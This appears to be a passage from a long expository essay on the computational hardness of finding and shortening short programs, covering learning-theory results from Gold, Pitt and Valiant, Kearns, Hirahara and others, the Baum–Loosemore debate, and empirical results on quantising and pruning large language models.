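Suppose the program needs 1,000 steps and the computer does a billion steps a second. The search takes about 4 seconds if the program has 20 bits, 72 minutes if it has 30, and 143 years if it has 50.

A variant of Levin's search runs programs that propose solutions to a problem and checks each proposal. It is optimal up to a constant factor, because any faster method is itself a program that the search will eventually run. But if the faster method takes 1,000 bits to write down, that factor is about 2^1000.

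### Small automata and small networks

With a time limit, the search for a short program becomes a problem in NP, because anyone can check a proposed program of at most s bits by running it on the examples for at most t steps. If every problem in NP had a fast solution, practically every class of rules would have a fast learner (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). Most of the hardness results below therefore assume that some problems in NP have no fast solution, and many also assume that random numbers don't help.

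In an early example, E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-hard to find the smallest finite automaton that agrees with a list of strings labelled yes or no. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time, changes state as it goes, and outputs yes or no at the end. For example, an automaton with two states can tell whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s.

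Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later showed that settling for a somewhat larger automaton doesn't help. If the smallest one has k states, no fast method is guaranteed to find one with fewer than k², k^10, or any other fixed power of k states.

Identifying an automaton is much easier for a learner that can ask questions. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that such a learner can do it in polynomial time if it can ask whether the automaton accepts any string it chooses and gets a counterexample whenever it proposes a wrong automaton. An animal that can act on things and observe the results is somewhat closer to Angluin's learner than to Gold's, although it isn't guaranteed a counterexample when its guess is wrong.

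*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) proves a similar result for a tiny neural network. Two nodes read the n inputs, and a third reads the outputs of those two. Each node outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. It is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds reproduces a given list of examples. With a single node the problem is easy, because each example is a linear inequality in the weights, and linear programming solves systems of those quickly.

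Even a single node becomes hard to train if we restrict its weights to 0 or 1. Such a node can express rules like "it's an elephant if it has at least five of these twelve features", where the features include a trunk and big ears. The learner has to find out which features count and how many of them are needed. Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) that no fast learner can always find a rule of this type that predicts well. If the weights can be any numbers, linear programming succeeds, even though the learner has more rules to choose from.

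### One concept, two ways to write it

Pitt and Valiant found the same effect in rules such as "approve the loan if the applicant has a job and no debts, or owns a house and has savings, or has a guarantor". This is a three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula, and each of its three lists of conditions is a term.

Finding a three-term formula that fits the examples is NP-hard, because we can rewrite a problem of scheduling exams into three slots as a set of examples. Servedio gives the construction. Suppose there are four exams, where exams 1, 2 and 3 all clash with one another and exam 4 clashes only with exam 3. Each example has four bits, one for each exam.

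| Stands for | Bits | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Exam 1 | 0111 | yes |
| Exam 2 | 1011 | yes |
| Exam 3 | 1101 | yes |
| Exam 4 | 1110 | yes |
| Clash of 1 and 2 | 0011 | no |
| Clash of 1 and 3 | 0101 | no |
| Clash of 2 and 3 | 1001 | no |
| Clash of 3 and 4 | 1100 | no |

One valid timetable puts exams 1 and 4 in the first slot, exam 2 in the second and exam 3 in the third. To turn it into a formula, we write one term for each slot, which requires a 1 for every exam that is *not* in that slot:

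(x₂ and x₃) or (x₁ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₁ and x₂ and x₄).

The example for exam 4 satisfies the first term, because its only 0 is at x₄, which the term leaves out. The example for the clash between exams 3 and 4 could satisfy only a term that leaves out both x₃ and x₄. No term does, because the two exams are in different slots. Conversely, any three-term formula that fits all eight examples gives a timetable if we put each exam in the slot of a term that its example satisfies.

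If a learner draws its examples at random from this list and its error must be below one in eight, its rule must be right on every example. So a fast learner that always produced three-term formulas would also be a fast method for making timetables.

Pitt and Valiant proved that for rules with k ≥ 4 terms, the task stays infeasible even if the learner may use up to 2k − 3 terms, or 17 for a ten-term rule. Servedio reports a much stronger result from 2008, which shows that no fast method always succeeds even if the true rule has only two terms, and the learner may use a hundred and needs to be right only 51% of the time.

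Yet an algorithm can learn the same concepts quickly, using a method that Pitt and Valiant credit to R. Boppana. The formula "(a and b) or c or d" means the same as "(a or c or d) and (b or c or d)". In the same way, we can rewrite every three-term formula as a 3-CNF formula, a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause has at most three alternatives. The algorithm starts with every possible clause and deletes those that some positive example violates. The clauses of the true rule are never deleted, so the remaining list also rejects every negative example in the sample.

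Learning a list of clauses instead of a three-term formula requires more data, and the resulting rule can be longer. With 100 yes/no features, there are 27^100 three-term formulas, since each feature can appear, appear negated, or be absent in each of the three terms. For 5% error and 99% confidence, the Occam bound requires about 6,700 examples. There are about 1.3 million possible clauses, so for lists of clauses the bound requires about 18 million examples. A three-term formula takes at most 476 bits to write down, while a list of clauses can take 1.3 million bits.

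That list is still 14 times shorter than the 18 million labels it accounts for, so it is an Occam program. Prediction is easy in this case, and the difficulty comes from requiring the answer in a particular form. Baum's claim that finding Occam representations is NP-hard in "any interesting hypothesis space" can therefore be true of a class even if a fast learner predicts the class's concepts well.

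### Hardness whatever the form of the answer

Michael Kearns and Valiant looked for rules that no fast learner could predict in *any* form, and found them in cryptography. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message to Alice, but only Alice has the secret key to decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each one gives her an encrypted text with its correct decryption, which is a labelled example of Alice's decryption rule. If a fast learner could turn these examples into a good predictor, the eavesdropper could read Alice's messages.

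Servedio works through a version of this with the RSA cipher. Alice multiplies two secret primes, say 5 and 11, and publishes the product, 55. To encrypt 7, the sender cubes it and takes the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 13. To decrypt it, Alice uses her primes to calculate the right power, 27. She raises 13 to that power and takes the remainder again, which gives 7. With primes of several hundred digits, nobody knows a fast way to find the right power from the product alone.

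Alice's decryption program is fast and short. If it takes 5,000 bits, most of them for the key, the Occam bound implies that about 69,000 examples contain enough information to predict any one bit of the message with at most 5% error. With that many examples, the only obstacle is finding a short program that fits them.

This also applies to some simpler rules. Decryption involves raising a number to a large power, which takes a lot of computation. Kearns and Valiant removed most of that computation by adding the number's square, fourth power, eighth power and so on to the input, which the eavesdropper can work out herself. Decryption then only requires multiplying some of these numbers together, which a much simpler circuit can do. With similar ideas, they showed that if such ciphers are secure, no fast learner can predict the answers of finite automata from examples, even with the freer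 choice of form that made three-term formulas learnable.

These proofs let the examples come from an unusual source, but learning can be hard with ordinary inputs too. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) proved that if local pseudorandom generators exist, shallow neural networks are hard to learn even when the inputs follow the Gaussian bell curve. These generators stretch a short random string into a longer one that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random bits, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits. The network that labels the inputs, however, comes from a family chosen to be hard.

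Such assumptions can turn out to be false. Daniely and other colleagues had based earlier results on a stronger assumption about random logic puzzles, but a fast algorithm soon refuted it. Servedio reports that later proofs reach similar conclusions from weaker assumptions that have survived much scrutiny.

None of these results shows that prediction is NP-hard, since breaking a cipher may be much easier than the hardest problems in NP. Hirahara (2022) explains in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that a common type of proof can't establish NP-hardness for a learner that may answer in any form, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a few levels. Few computer scientists expect such a collapse. So Baum's "NP-hard" fits a learner that has to answer in a particular form. The evidence that prediction in general is hard comes from cryptography.

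### Parity, with and without noise

A parity rule outputs yes if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of the input are 1. With 100 input bits there are 2^100 possible subsets, too many to try one by one. But each example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and these equations can be solved with school algebra.

Suppose there are three bits, and the label is 1 for 110 and 011, and 0 for 111. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ each be 1 if the corresponding bit belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it doesn't. Then, modulo 2, a₁ + a₂ = 1, a₂ + a₃ = 1 and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0. Adding the first and last equations gives a₃ = 1, so a₂ = 0 and a₁ = 1, and the hidden subset consists of the first and third bits. For 100 bits, this method (Gaussian elimination) takes around a million steps.

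Gaussian elimination becomes unreliable if each label is flipped with a probability of 10%, because it adds equations together and their errors accumulate. The sum of ten equations is right only 55% of the time, and the sum of 50 is right barely more than half the time. The hidden rule is just as short as before, and a moderate number of examples still determines it. But the best method that Servedio reports takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps for n bits, which is only slightly better than trying every subset. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists.

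Kearns proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that no efficient learner can learn parity if it sees no individual examples and can only request statistics about them, such as how often the label is 1 when the third bit is 1. If the inputs are random, any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of them, so almost every statistic looks the same whichever subset is hidden.

### Learning programs in general

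Automata and three-term formulas are special languages, but premise 3 is about programs. Ker-I Ko asked in 1990 whether it is NP-hard to decide if some program of at most s bits fits a list of examples within t steps. He also proved that most of the usual proof methods could not settle the question. More than thirty years later, Hirahara showed that the problem is NP-hard under randomised reductions, so a fast solution would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP.

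In Hirahara's proof, no fast method can tell two situations apart. Either a fast program of s bits labels all the examples correctly, or every program of up to s × n^ε bits does hardly better than a coin toss, even with unlimited running time. (Here n is the number of input bits, and ε shrinks very slowly as n grows.)

Of these theorems, this one comes closest to premise 3, because nothing is more general than a program. But Gaussian elimination quickly finds a parity rule that fits the examples, and n bits are enough to write it down. With 1,000 input bits, about 14,000 examples would guarantee that this rule has at most 5% error on new cases. Here too, the only hard part is shortness: it is NP-hard to decide whether a much shorter program would fit.

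Hirahara also proved that it is NP-hard to compute the time-bounded complexity of a string with some bits unspecified. As of 2022, nobody had proved this for a fully specified string, although the question is old. Levin reportedly delayed his 1973 paper because he hoped to include a proof of a closely related statement about circuits.

*A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) studies average-case difficulty instead. The learner must estimate the length of the shortest program that is right on *nearly* all examples. The source of the examples has a parameter ℓ, roughly the number of bits of outside advice needed to generate an example. The paper proves that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficiently generated collection of such problems makes this length hard to estimate on average, even to within a constant multiple of ℓ.

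If encryption is secure, estimating program length is hard for typical problems from *some* source. But the proof doesn't connect that source with the data an animal gets from the world.

### Baum and Loosemore

Baum and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued on a mailing list in 2006 about whether such theorems were relevant. Baum had summarised his case by saying that evolution found a very compact program and that finding such programs is NP-hard. Loosemore replied that this assumed the point in dispute. Baum answered that he wasn't claiming a rigorous proof, but that the problem had turned out to be NP-hard in every case rich enough to be interesting, so expecting the same of thought was "the way to bet".

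Loosemore objected that nobody had formalised the problem. A proof of NP-hardness needs an exact statement of the problem, and the only ones he had seen, about learning grammars, relied on assumptions he found wildly implausible. He was right that no theorem covered the design of a mind, as Baum had conceded. Hirahara's theorem has since answered part of the objection, because it covers programs in general, but nobody has formalised the task that evolution faced.

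Baum's generalisation from past cases is also weaker than it sounds, because parity without noise, 3-CNF formulas and single nodes with unrestricted weights all have fast learning algorithms. He could reply that these classes aren't rich enough to be interesting, but "interesting" would then mean almost the same as "hard to learn".

Loosemore also argued that NP-hardness describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and doesn't determine how hard a single case is. In his made-up example, evolving a language mechanism with N basic concepts takes (N/7 + 1)^6 planet-years, where a planet-year is a year of random work by all the human DNA on one planet. Three hundred concepts would take about 7 billion planet-years, but seven would take only 64.

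He then said that because this cost is polynomial, one could in a sense call the problem NP-hard. That gets the term backwards. If an NP-hard problem had a method with polynomial cost, every problem in NP would have one too. But his argument still holds, because even if the cost were 2^N planet-years, seven concepts would take only 128 planet-years.

The argument helps Loosemore only if the relevant N is small, and Baum estimates that the human program is 80 million bits long. But it isn't clear that we should count bits. In his 2009 abstract, Baum proposes to keep the search small by dividing a program into half a dozen tasks, each of which combines a handful of meaningful modules. Suppose there are 100 modules and each of six tasks needs five of them. Searching for the tasks one at a time means trying 6 × 10^10 combinations, while searching for all thirty choices at once means trying 10^60.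 So Baum's plan for building such programs depends on the particular case being much easier than the general one.

Baum admitted that NP-hard problems need not be hard on average, but he thought it wishful to count on this. He told Loosemore that anyone who doubts that these problems are hard shouldn't use cryptography, which relies on even stronger assumptions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because cryptographers pick their keys at random to hide a rule from observers. There is no reason to think that the regularities of the physical world are hidden in this way, and if they all were, no animal could have learned anything.

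Loosemore's last objection was that learning theorists define generalisation narrowly so that they can prove things about it, while human generalisation is probably a cluster of much more complicated processes. The definition does leave a lot out, such as coping with a change in the source of the examples, but adding these requirements wouldn't make the task easier.

A better objection is that the definition demands too much. A PAC learner has to succeed for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples. People don't do that, since nobody learns to decrypt RSA by looking at examples. Pitt and Valiant made a similar point in 1988, cautioning that their proofs show infeasibility only for particular distributions and that learning might still be feasible for natural ones.

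### What gradient descent finds

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is the best test of whether natural problems are easier than the worst case. It starts with random weights and calculates whether raising or lowering each one slightly would reduce the loss. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process with new examples.

If NP contains any hard problems, Blum and Rivest's theorem implies that gradient descent fails on some sets of examples even for three nodes. Yet it has trained networks with billions of weights to predict text well. Both can be true because the theorem is about fitting the worst possible examples perfectly with a network of fixed size. Engineers accept an imperfect fit to real-world data. They also use networks that may be far larger than the task needs, which gives the learner the kind of freedom that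 made 3-CNF formulas easier to learn than three-term formulas.

Gradient descent needs a lot of computation to succeed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8 × 10^23 operations. With that many steps, Levin's search would be guaranteed to find only programs shorter than 80 bits. Gradient descent must therefore use some structure in the data that makes exhaustive search unnecessary.

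Recent theory gives some idea of what that structure is. Each step of gradient descent normally averages over many examples, so gradient descent is similar to Kearns's learner, which has access only to statistics, and should do badly on parity. Suppose the answer is the parity of ten hidden bits out of 1,000. A network that has found nine of the ten predicts no better than one that has found none, so there is no partial success to build on.

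It is different if the answer rewards partial knowledge. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that multiplying bits gives their parity, and let the target be

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … ,

continuing up to the product of all ten bits. Now x₁ alone already helps to predict the answer. Once the network uses x₁, the second term makes x₂ useful, and so on.

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues, who named these targets staircases, proved in 2021 that a form of gradient descent learns them efficiently. In 2023 they proposed that the difficulty depends on the "leap", the largest number of new bits the network has to discover at once. For n input bits, they expect the number of steps to grow roughly like n to the power of the leap, and at least like n². For 1,000 bits, that is about a million steps for the staircase and 10^30 for the parity of ten bits. They proved this for a restricted type of two-layer network and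 conjectured that it holds more generally.

Servedio describes the same contrast for learners of any kind. Suppose a rule depends on only k of n random input bits. The fastest known method for learning it takes around n^(0.6k) steps, because the relevant bits may be useless until the learner has found them all. If the rule is monotone, meaning that switching a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from yes to no, each relevant bit is useful by itself. The number of steps then depends on 2^k and a fixed power of n, which is far less when n is large.

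Baum's evolving agents had the same need for partial credit, which he supplied for the coloured blocks but not for Rubik's cube.

The success of gradient descent is therefore evidence about the data as much as about the method. Because training works, we can infer that text and images probably contain many regularities that a learner can pick up one at a time, each improving prediction a little. If this is right, finding an Occam program for natural data takes a lot of computation but is feasible, even though finding the shortest one may not be.

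## Whether a program already found can be compressed further

The results on search concern someone who has only data. Premise 4 concerns someone who already has a working program and wants a shorter one. There are three different claims one could make about such a program:

- (a) If it is the shortest program for its data, nothing can compress it by more than a constant number of bits.
- (b) In general, nobody can prove that it is the shortest.
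- (c) Even if it is far from the shortest, shortening it may be infeasible.

Claims (a) and (b) are theorems, but only (c) bears on minds and trained networks, because nobody thinks evolution or training finds the shortest program.

### The shortest program

A compressed copy of the shortest program, plus a decompressor and an instruction to run the result, is also a program for the same data, so together they cannot be shorter than the original. Compression can therefore save no more bits than the decompressor and the instruction take up. If they take 10,000 bits, a shortest program of 80 million bits (Baum's figure for the one in human DNA) could shrink by at most one part in 8,000.

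This also gives a way to test whether a program is the shortest that produces its output. If zip takes a tenth off a long program, a shorter one exists. Human DNA fails the test because it contains many repeated stretches. Passing is only weak evidence, because zip misses many patterns. For example, it can't compress the digits of pi down to the short program that generates them.

### Chaitin's theorem

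If you have a shorter program, you can easily show that the original isn't the shortest by running both and comparing their output. Proving that no shorter program exists is harder, because you have to rule out every candidate, including those that run for a very long time. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that no such proof is possible above a ceiling on provable complexity, which is roughly 100,000 bits for natural theories. Baum's figure of 80 million bits is 800 times that ceiling, so even if evolution had found the shortest program, no mathematician could prove it from the usual axioms.

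The ceiling on the length of programs that a theory can prove shortest is roughly the length of a program that lists the theory's proofs, so adding axioms can raise it. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on whether a closed system can improve itself, describes a similar limit for programs that decide whether other programs ever stop. They can do this for all programs only up to about their own size. The essay stresses that actual programs of this kind would fall far short of that limit. Proofs that a program is the shortest probably also stop well below the ceiling.

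Chaitin's theorem does not prevent a program from being shortened, since that only requires finding a shorter program with the same output. The theorem also does not apply to time-bounded complexity, where the obstacle is the amount of computation the search requires rather than a logical limit.

Claim (c) is interesting only if the shorter program has to run in a reasonable time, as another example from the essay shows. If a program simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms and prints the winner, the winner's Kolmogorov complexity is no more than the length of that program, however intricate the winner is. An evolved program can therefore have a very short description that nobody could ever run.

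### Domains in a crystal

In his 2006 exchange with Loosemore, Baum agreed that evolution didn't need to find the shortest program and that there was no reason to believe it had. It needed only a program that was good enough, but he thought even that was typically NP-hard to find. He expected such problems to have exponentially many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves, and these to look quite different in detail.

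Baum's example was the domain structure of crystals. When a liquid solidifies, crystals start to form in many places at once, each with its atoms lined up in its own direction. They grow until they meet, which leaves a patchwork of domains with mismatched borders. A single crystal would have less energy, but an atom that turned to match the neighbouring domain would no longer match its own. If you melt the material and cool it again, you get a different patchwork. He thought evolution had similarly picked one conceptual structure out of many that would have worked equally well.

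Programs get stuck in the same way. Consider one that prints the first 1,000 square numbers from a stored list. Deleting an entry or changing a digit makes the output wrong, so a search that makes only small changes can't shorten the program. But a loop that multiplies each number by itself does the same job and is far shorter, and any programmer would think of it immediately. Even crystals aren't permanently stuck, because when metalworkers heat a metal without melting it, some domains grow and others shrink.

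Baum's picture explains why an evolved program is probably not the shortest possible, and why evolution doesn't shorten it further. It doesn't show that an engineer with a copy of the program and other methods would also fail to shorten it.

### A megabyte from 256 bits

If standard assumptions in cryptography are true, there are programs that nobody can shorten even though a much shorter program with the same output exists. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of 256 bits into a megabyte, or 8 million bits, that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. The generator and seed together take perhaps 10,000 bits, and they form a fast program that produces the megabyte and is 800 times shorter.

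If someone is given a program that contains the megabyte and an instruction to print it, they can read every line and run it as often as they like, but this doesn't help them compress the program. Even if they know which generator produced the megabyte, there are about 10^77 possible seeds, and a computer that tried a billion billion a second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to try them all.

If the generator is secure, there is no cleverer fast method either. By the counting argument, fewer than one in a million strings of coin flips have a program that saves more than 20 bits. So a fast compressor that saved 21 bits on most of the generator's outputs could be used to tell them from coin flips, which a secure generator rules out. Without the seed, no fast compressor can reliably save even 21 of the 8 million bits, although a program that saves 7.99 million exists.

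Claim (c) is therefore true of some programs. But this program is artificial, and it is hard to shorten only because someone chose a seed at random and kept it secret. Cryptographers can also disguise programs that do useful work, which they call obfuscation. Nobody deliberately disguises the programs that evolution and training produce, so the question is whether those programs have shorter versions that are hard to find by accident.

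### Small circuits and short formulas

A Boolean circuit combines input bits using AND, OR and NOT gates, and its truth table lists its output for every possible input. For example, the majority of three bits has the truth table 00010111, and the circuit "(a and b) or (c and (a or b))" computes it with four gates. The minimum circuit size problem asks whether a given truth table has a circuit with at most s gates. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes such a circuit as a compressed form of the table that lets one read off any single entry. With 30 inputs, the table for majority has over a billion entries, while a circuit needs only a few hundred gates.

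Work on this problem goes back to the 1950s, according to *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025), but nobody knows whether it is NP-hard. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) explains one reason NP-hardness is difficult to prove, which Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai discovered. A proof of the usual kind would also show that some problems solvable in exponential time have no circuits of polynomial size, and nobody knows how to prove that. It is also difficult when s is small, because very few tables have such small circuits, and a problem with so few "yes" cases can't be NP-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

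The truth table of a program with long inputs is too large to write out. Boolean formula minimisation is closer to premise 4, because the task is to start from a formula and find the shortest one that gives the same answer on every input. For example, "(a and b) or (a and not b)" shortens to "a".

Minimising a formula is NP-hard. We can write a formula that is true exactly when its variables describe a valid exam timetable. If no valid timetable exists, the formula is never true, so its shortest equivalent is "false". A fast method for minimising formulas would therefore also determine whether a valid timetable exists.

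The problem is probably even harder than that. A clerk can check a proposed timetable quickly, but checking a proposed shorter formula means confirming that it agrees with the original on every input, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 inputs. Problems of this form, where one must decide whether there is a single y that works for every z, make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Buchfuhrer and Umans proved in *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008) that minimising formulas is as hard as any problem at that level, as researchers had long conjectured.

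So in the worst case, shortening an existing program without changing what it does seems harder than finding a short program to fit some data. The shortened program has to match the original on every input, while a program fitted to data only has to match a list of examples, which is quick to check.

This too is a worst-case result, and easier cases are common. Buchfuhrer's thesis, *The complexity of formula minimization*, proves the same hardness for a type of three-level formula that efficient heuristics can shorten. *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas*, by Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, shows that the difficulty depends on which connectives a formula may use. For each set of connectives, minimising is either possible in polynomial time or at least as hard as certifying that no timetable exists. If the only connective is "exclusive or", for example, cancelling variables that occur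 twice minimises the formula.

### One-way functions and the last few bits

Liu and Pass's theorem is about typical strings. It states that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. Half of the proof builds a one-way function from the difficulty of computing K^t. The function takes a number ℓ and a string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. It is quick to compute, but reversing it requires finding an ℓ-bit program with a given output. Anyone who could do that reliably could try ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until they found the shortest program for that output.

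The other half starts from a pseudorandom generator. An algorithm that computed K^t for *every* string would expose the generator's outputs, just as a good compressor would in the megabyte example. But an algorithm that is right on *most* strings could be wrong about all of these outputs, because they make up at most 2^256 of the 2^8,000,000 strings. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm that is right on nearly all strings can't be wrong about most of them.

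The difficulty concerns very few bits. If we guess that the shortest program for a random million-bit string is as long as the string, we will be right to within about 20 bits for all but about one string in a million. Liu and Pass show that if K^t is mildly hard to compute, no fast algorithm does much better than this guess, even if an error of 20 bits counts as correct. Their result matters for cryptography, but it doesn't bear on whether someone can halve the size of a 14-gigabyte network.

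Cryptography provides examples of strings that could be compressed further, but in ways nobody can find. The possible reduction in length is enormous for rare, artificial strings and tiny for typical random ones. A trained network is neither an artificial string of this kind nor a typical random string.

### What nobody has proved

Meta-complexity studies how hard it is to determine the complexity of a given object, such as a string or a truth table. Goldberg and colleagues survey what is known about deciding whether K^t(x) is at most s. This problem is in NP and has no polynomial-time algorithm if one-way functions exist, but nobody knows whether it is NP-complete. *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Minimal Quantum Cryptography* (2025) reports the same for the minimum circuit size problem.

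A proof of (c) without assumptions would have to show that NP contains hard problems, and whether it does is the most famous open question in computer science. Whether Levin's measure Kt, which counts running time as well as program length, can be computed in polynomial time seems an easier question, but it is also open. Computing Kt may take exponential time. Researchers have proved that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time method, but they haven't proved that computing Kt is one of them.

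Variants of the problem have seen more progress. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) lists several, including one that Liu and Pass defined in a later paper. That variant is NP-complete under randomised reductions, and it is mildly hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. But worst-case hardness may still not imply average-case hardness. In their 2026 paper, Goldberg and colleagues restated this question for the polynomial hierarchy as one about making a coarse and a fine estimate of program length. They proved that the two tasks are equally hard on average, and that no "relativising" argument can settle the matter for the worst case. Relativising arguments, which include many standard proofs, still work if every program gets access to the same extra solver.

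Cavalar and his colleagues studied a version in which the shorter circuit must be correct only on a given list of labelled n-bit examples and may behave differently on other inputs. The circuits are monotone, meaning they use AND and OR but not NOT. Cavalar and his colleagues prove that, for any fixed c above 1, it takes more than polynomial time to distinguish lists that some monotone formula of size n fits from lists that no monotone circuit of size n^c fits. The proof assumes that a standard NP problem with n variables takes exponential time, even for randomized algorithms.

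Anyone who has the examples can immediately write down a long monotone circuit that fits them. For each "yes" example it checks whether all the 1s of that example are present, and it answers yes if any of these checks succeeds. So the theorem also applies to shortening a program one already has, and the problem is still hard in the worst case even when the shorter program only has to be right on a list of examples. But the theorem doesn't cover circuits trained on natural data.

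### Shrinking trained networks

Engineers routinely shrink trained networks because smaller ones need less memory and are cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, for example, a weight takes one of 16 values, and a group of 128 weights might share a scale factor that sets how far apart the values are. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of the original.

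von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared seven such methods on more than 40 data sets. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024 with 8 billion weights, as a percentage of the original model's scores. The stored bits are an estimate that counts 16 bits for each surviving weight and, for the pruned networks, one bit per original weight to record which weights survived.

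| Method | Stored bits per original weight | Knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ (quantisation) | 4 | 99.8 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| GPTQ (quantisation) | 4 | 99.9 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| SmoothQuant (quantisation) | 8 | 97.2 | 87.6 | 96.5 |
| SparseGPT (pruning half the weights) | 9 | 85.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
| Wanda (pruning half the weights) | 9 | 83.7 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| Minitron-Width (pruning, then distillation) | 8 | 95.1 | 61.4 | 44.7 |
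| Minitron-Depth (pruning, then distillation) | 8 | 92.3 | 47.0 | 49.4 |

Quantisation to 4 bits makes the network about four times smaller, while pruning shrinks it by less than half and does more damage. In every row of the table, scores fall less on knowledge tests than on reasoning tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, pruning with Wanda reduced the model's score from 76.8% to 19.5%.

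Networks also differ in how much pruning they can withstand. For Qwen 2.5, an Alibaba model of similar size, the same pruning reduced the GSM8K score only from 86.7% to 75.8%. Some of the damage comes from the pruning method rather than from a lack of redundancy in the network. Pruning methods use a small sample of text to identify which weights matter, and von Rad and his colleagues improved the reasoning of pruned models by up to 50% in relative terms by choosing a sample that suited the task.

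### Below four bits

A model's quality falls quickly when its weights are rounded to fewer than 4 bits. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) found 4-bit weights nearly lossless and 3-bit weights much worse, especially on reasoning tasks. Rounding harms large models less than small ones. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), a 4-bit Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights had mostly losses below 4 percentage points on reasoning tasks, while one with 4 billion did far worse on a set of competition mathematics problems.

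*Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that at 2 bits per weight, the standard methods it studied, which round each weight separately, fell to about 29% accuracy, no better than guessing. A method that rounds groups of weights together reached 63% to 66%, so the collapse was a limit of the standard methods and not of the networks. This method keeps a list of typical groups, called a codebook, and replaces each group in the network with the number of the closest group in the list. With 65,536 groups of eight weights in the list, each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight.

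Other methods compress models further. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) converts the weights of reasoning models to three possible values, which takes 1.58 bits per weight. The codebook method in *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression* (2025) stores the smallest Llama 2 model at 1.5 bits per weight, or about 1.3 gigabytes instead of 14. The compressed model's loss on Wikipedia text is about 2.8 bits per token, compared with about 2.3 for the largest Llama 2 model compressed the same way. *BTC-LLM* (2025) uses 0.7 to 1.11 bits per weight, and at 0.7 bits the network is over 20 times smaller than at 16 bits.

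*Compression Trinity* (2026) points out that quantisation alone can compress a network only to a limited extent, and recommends combining it with other methods, such as pruning. So trained networks that haven't been compressed take up far more bits than they need, and (c) is false of them.

### Exactly or nearly the same

None of these smaller networks computes exactly the same function as the original. If every output has to stay the same, known methods save much less. The file compressors that Delétang and his colleagues tried on a network's weights reduced their size by only about a tenth.

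Premise 1 doesn't need exact preservation, because the Occam bound applies to any short program with few errors, however it was produced. But whether a compressed model is close enough to the original depends on what one measures. The 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 is nearly perfect on tests of knowledge but loses almost a fifth of its score on reasoning. von Rad and colleagues also found that a compressed model can do well on ordinary tasks without preserving the original's safety, fairness or privacy. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* describes another hidden change, that low-bit models write more tokens when they reason. A complete explanation of such a compressed network could therefore still be wrong about the original in cases the tests didn't cover.

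### At the floor

(c) might hold for the network that remains after the available methods have removed what they can. The best evidence for this concerns the signs of the weights (positive or negative). *Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) examined three types of trained network and found that the sizes of the weights compress well but the signs look random. Storing the signs exactly therefore seems to take one bit per weight, which the paper calls the one-bit wall. If the signs really are random, a method can use less than one bit per weight only by getting some of them wrong. A method that uses 0.7 bits per weight must get at least 5% of the signs wrong, even if it uses no bits on the sizes.

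But Sakai and Ichikawa found that most weights keep their starting sign during training, and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. The starting values come from a seeded pseudorandom generator, so real networks contain something very like the megabyte example. Anyone who knows the generator and the seed can reproduce the starting signs and then needs only a list of the changes. If training changed one sign in ten, that list would take about 0.47 bits per weight. Without the seed, the signs look like noise and take a full bit each.

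Finding the seed may be feasible in practice. The generators in machine-learning software are built for speed rather than secrecy, and people often choose small seeds such as 42. But someone who found the seed would have a shorter description of the network without having learned anything about what the network does.

People who control the training can avoid storing a separate bit for each weight's sign. Before training starts, Sakai and Ichikawa choose a pattern of signs that two thin matrices can generate, then train the network in a way that preserves the pattern. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million signs, which take 16.8 million bits to store at one bit each. Two matrices of 4,096 by 16 numbers, with 16 bits per number, could generate such a pattern from 2.1 million bits, an eighth as many.

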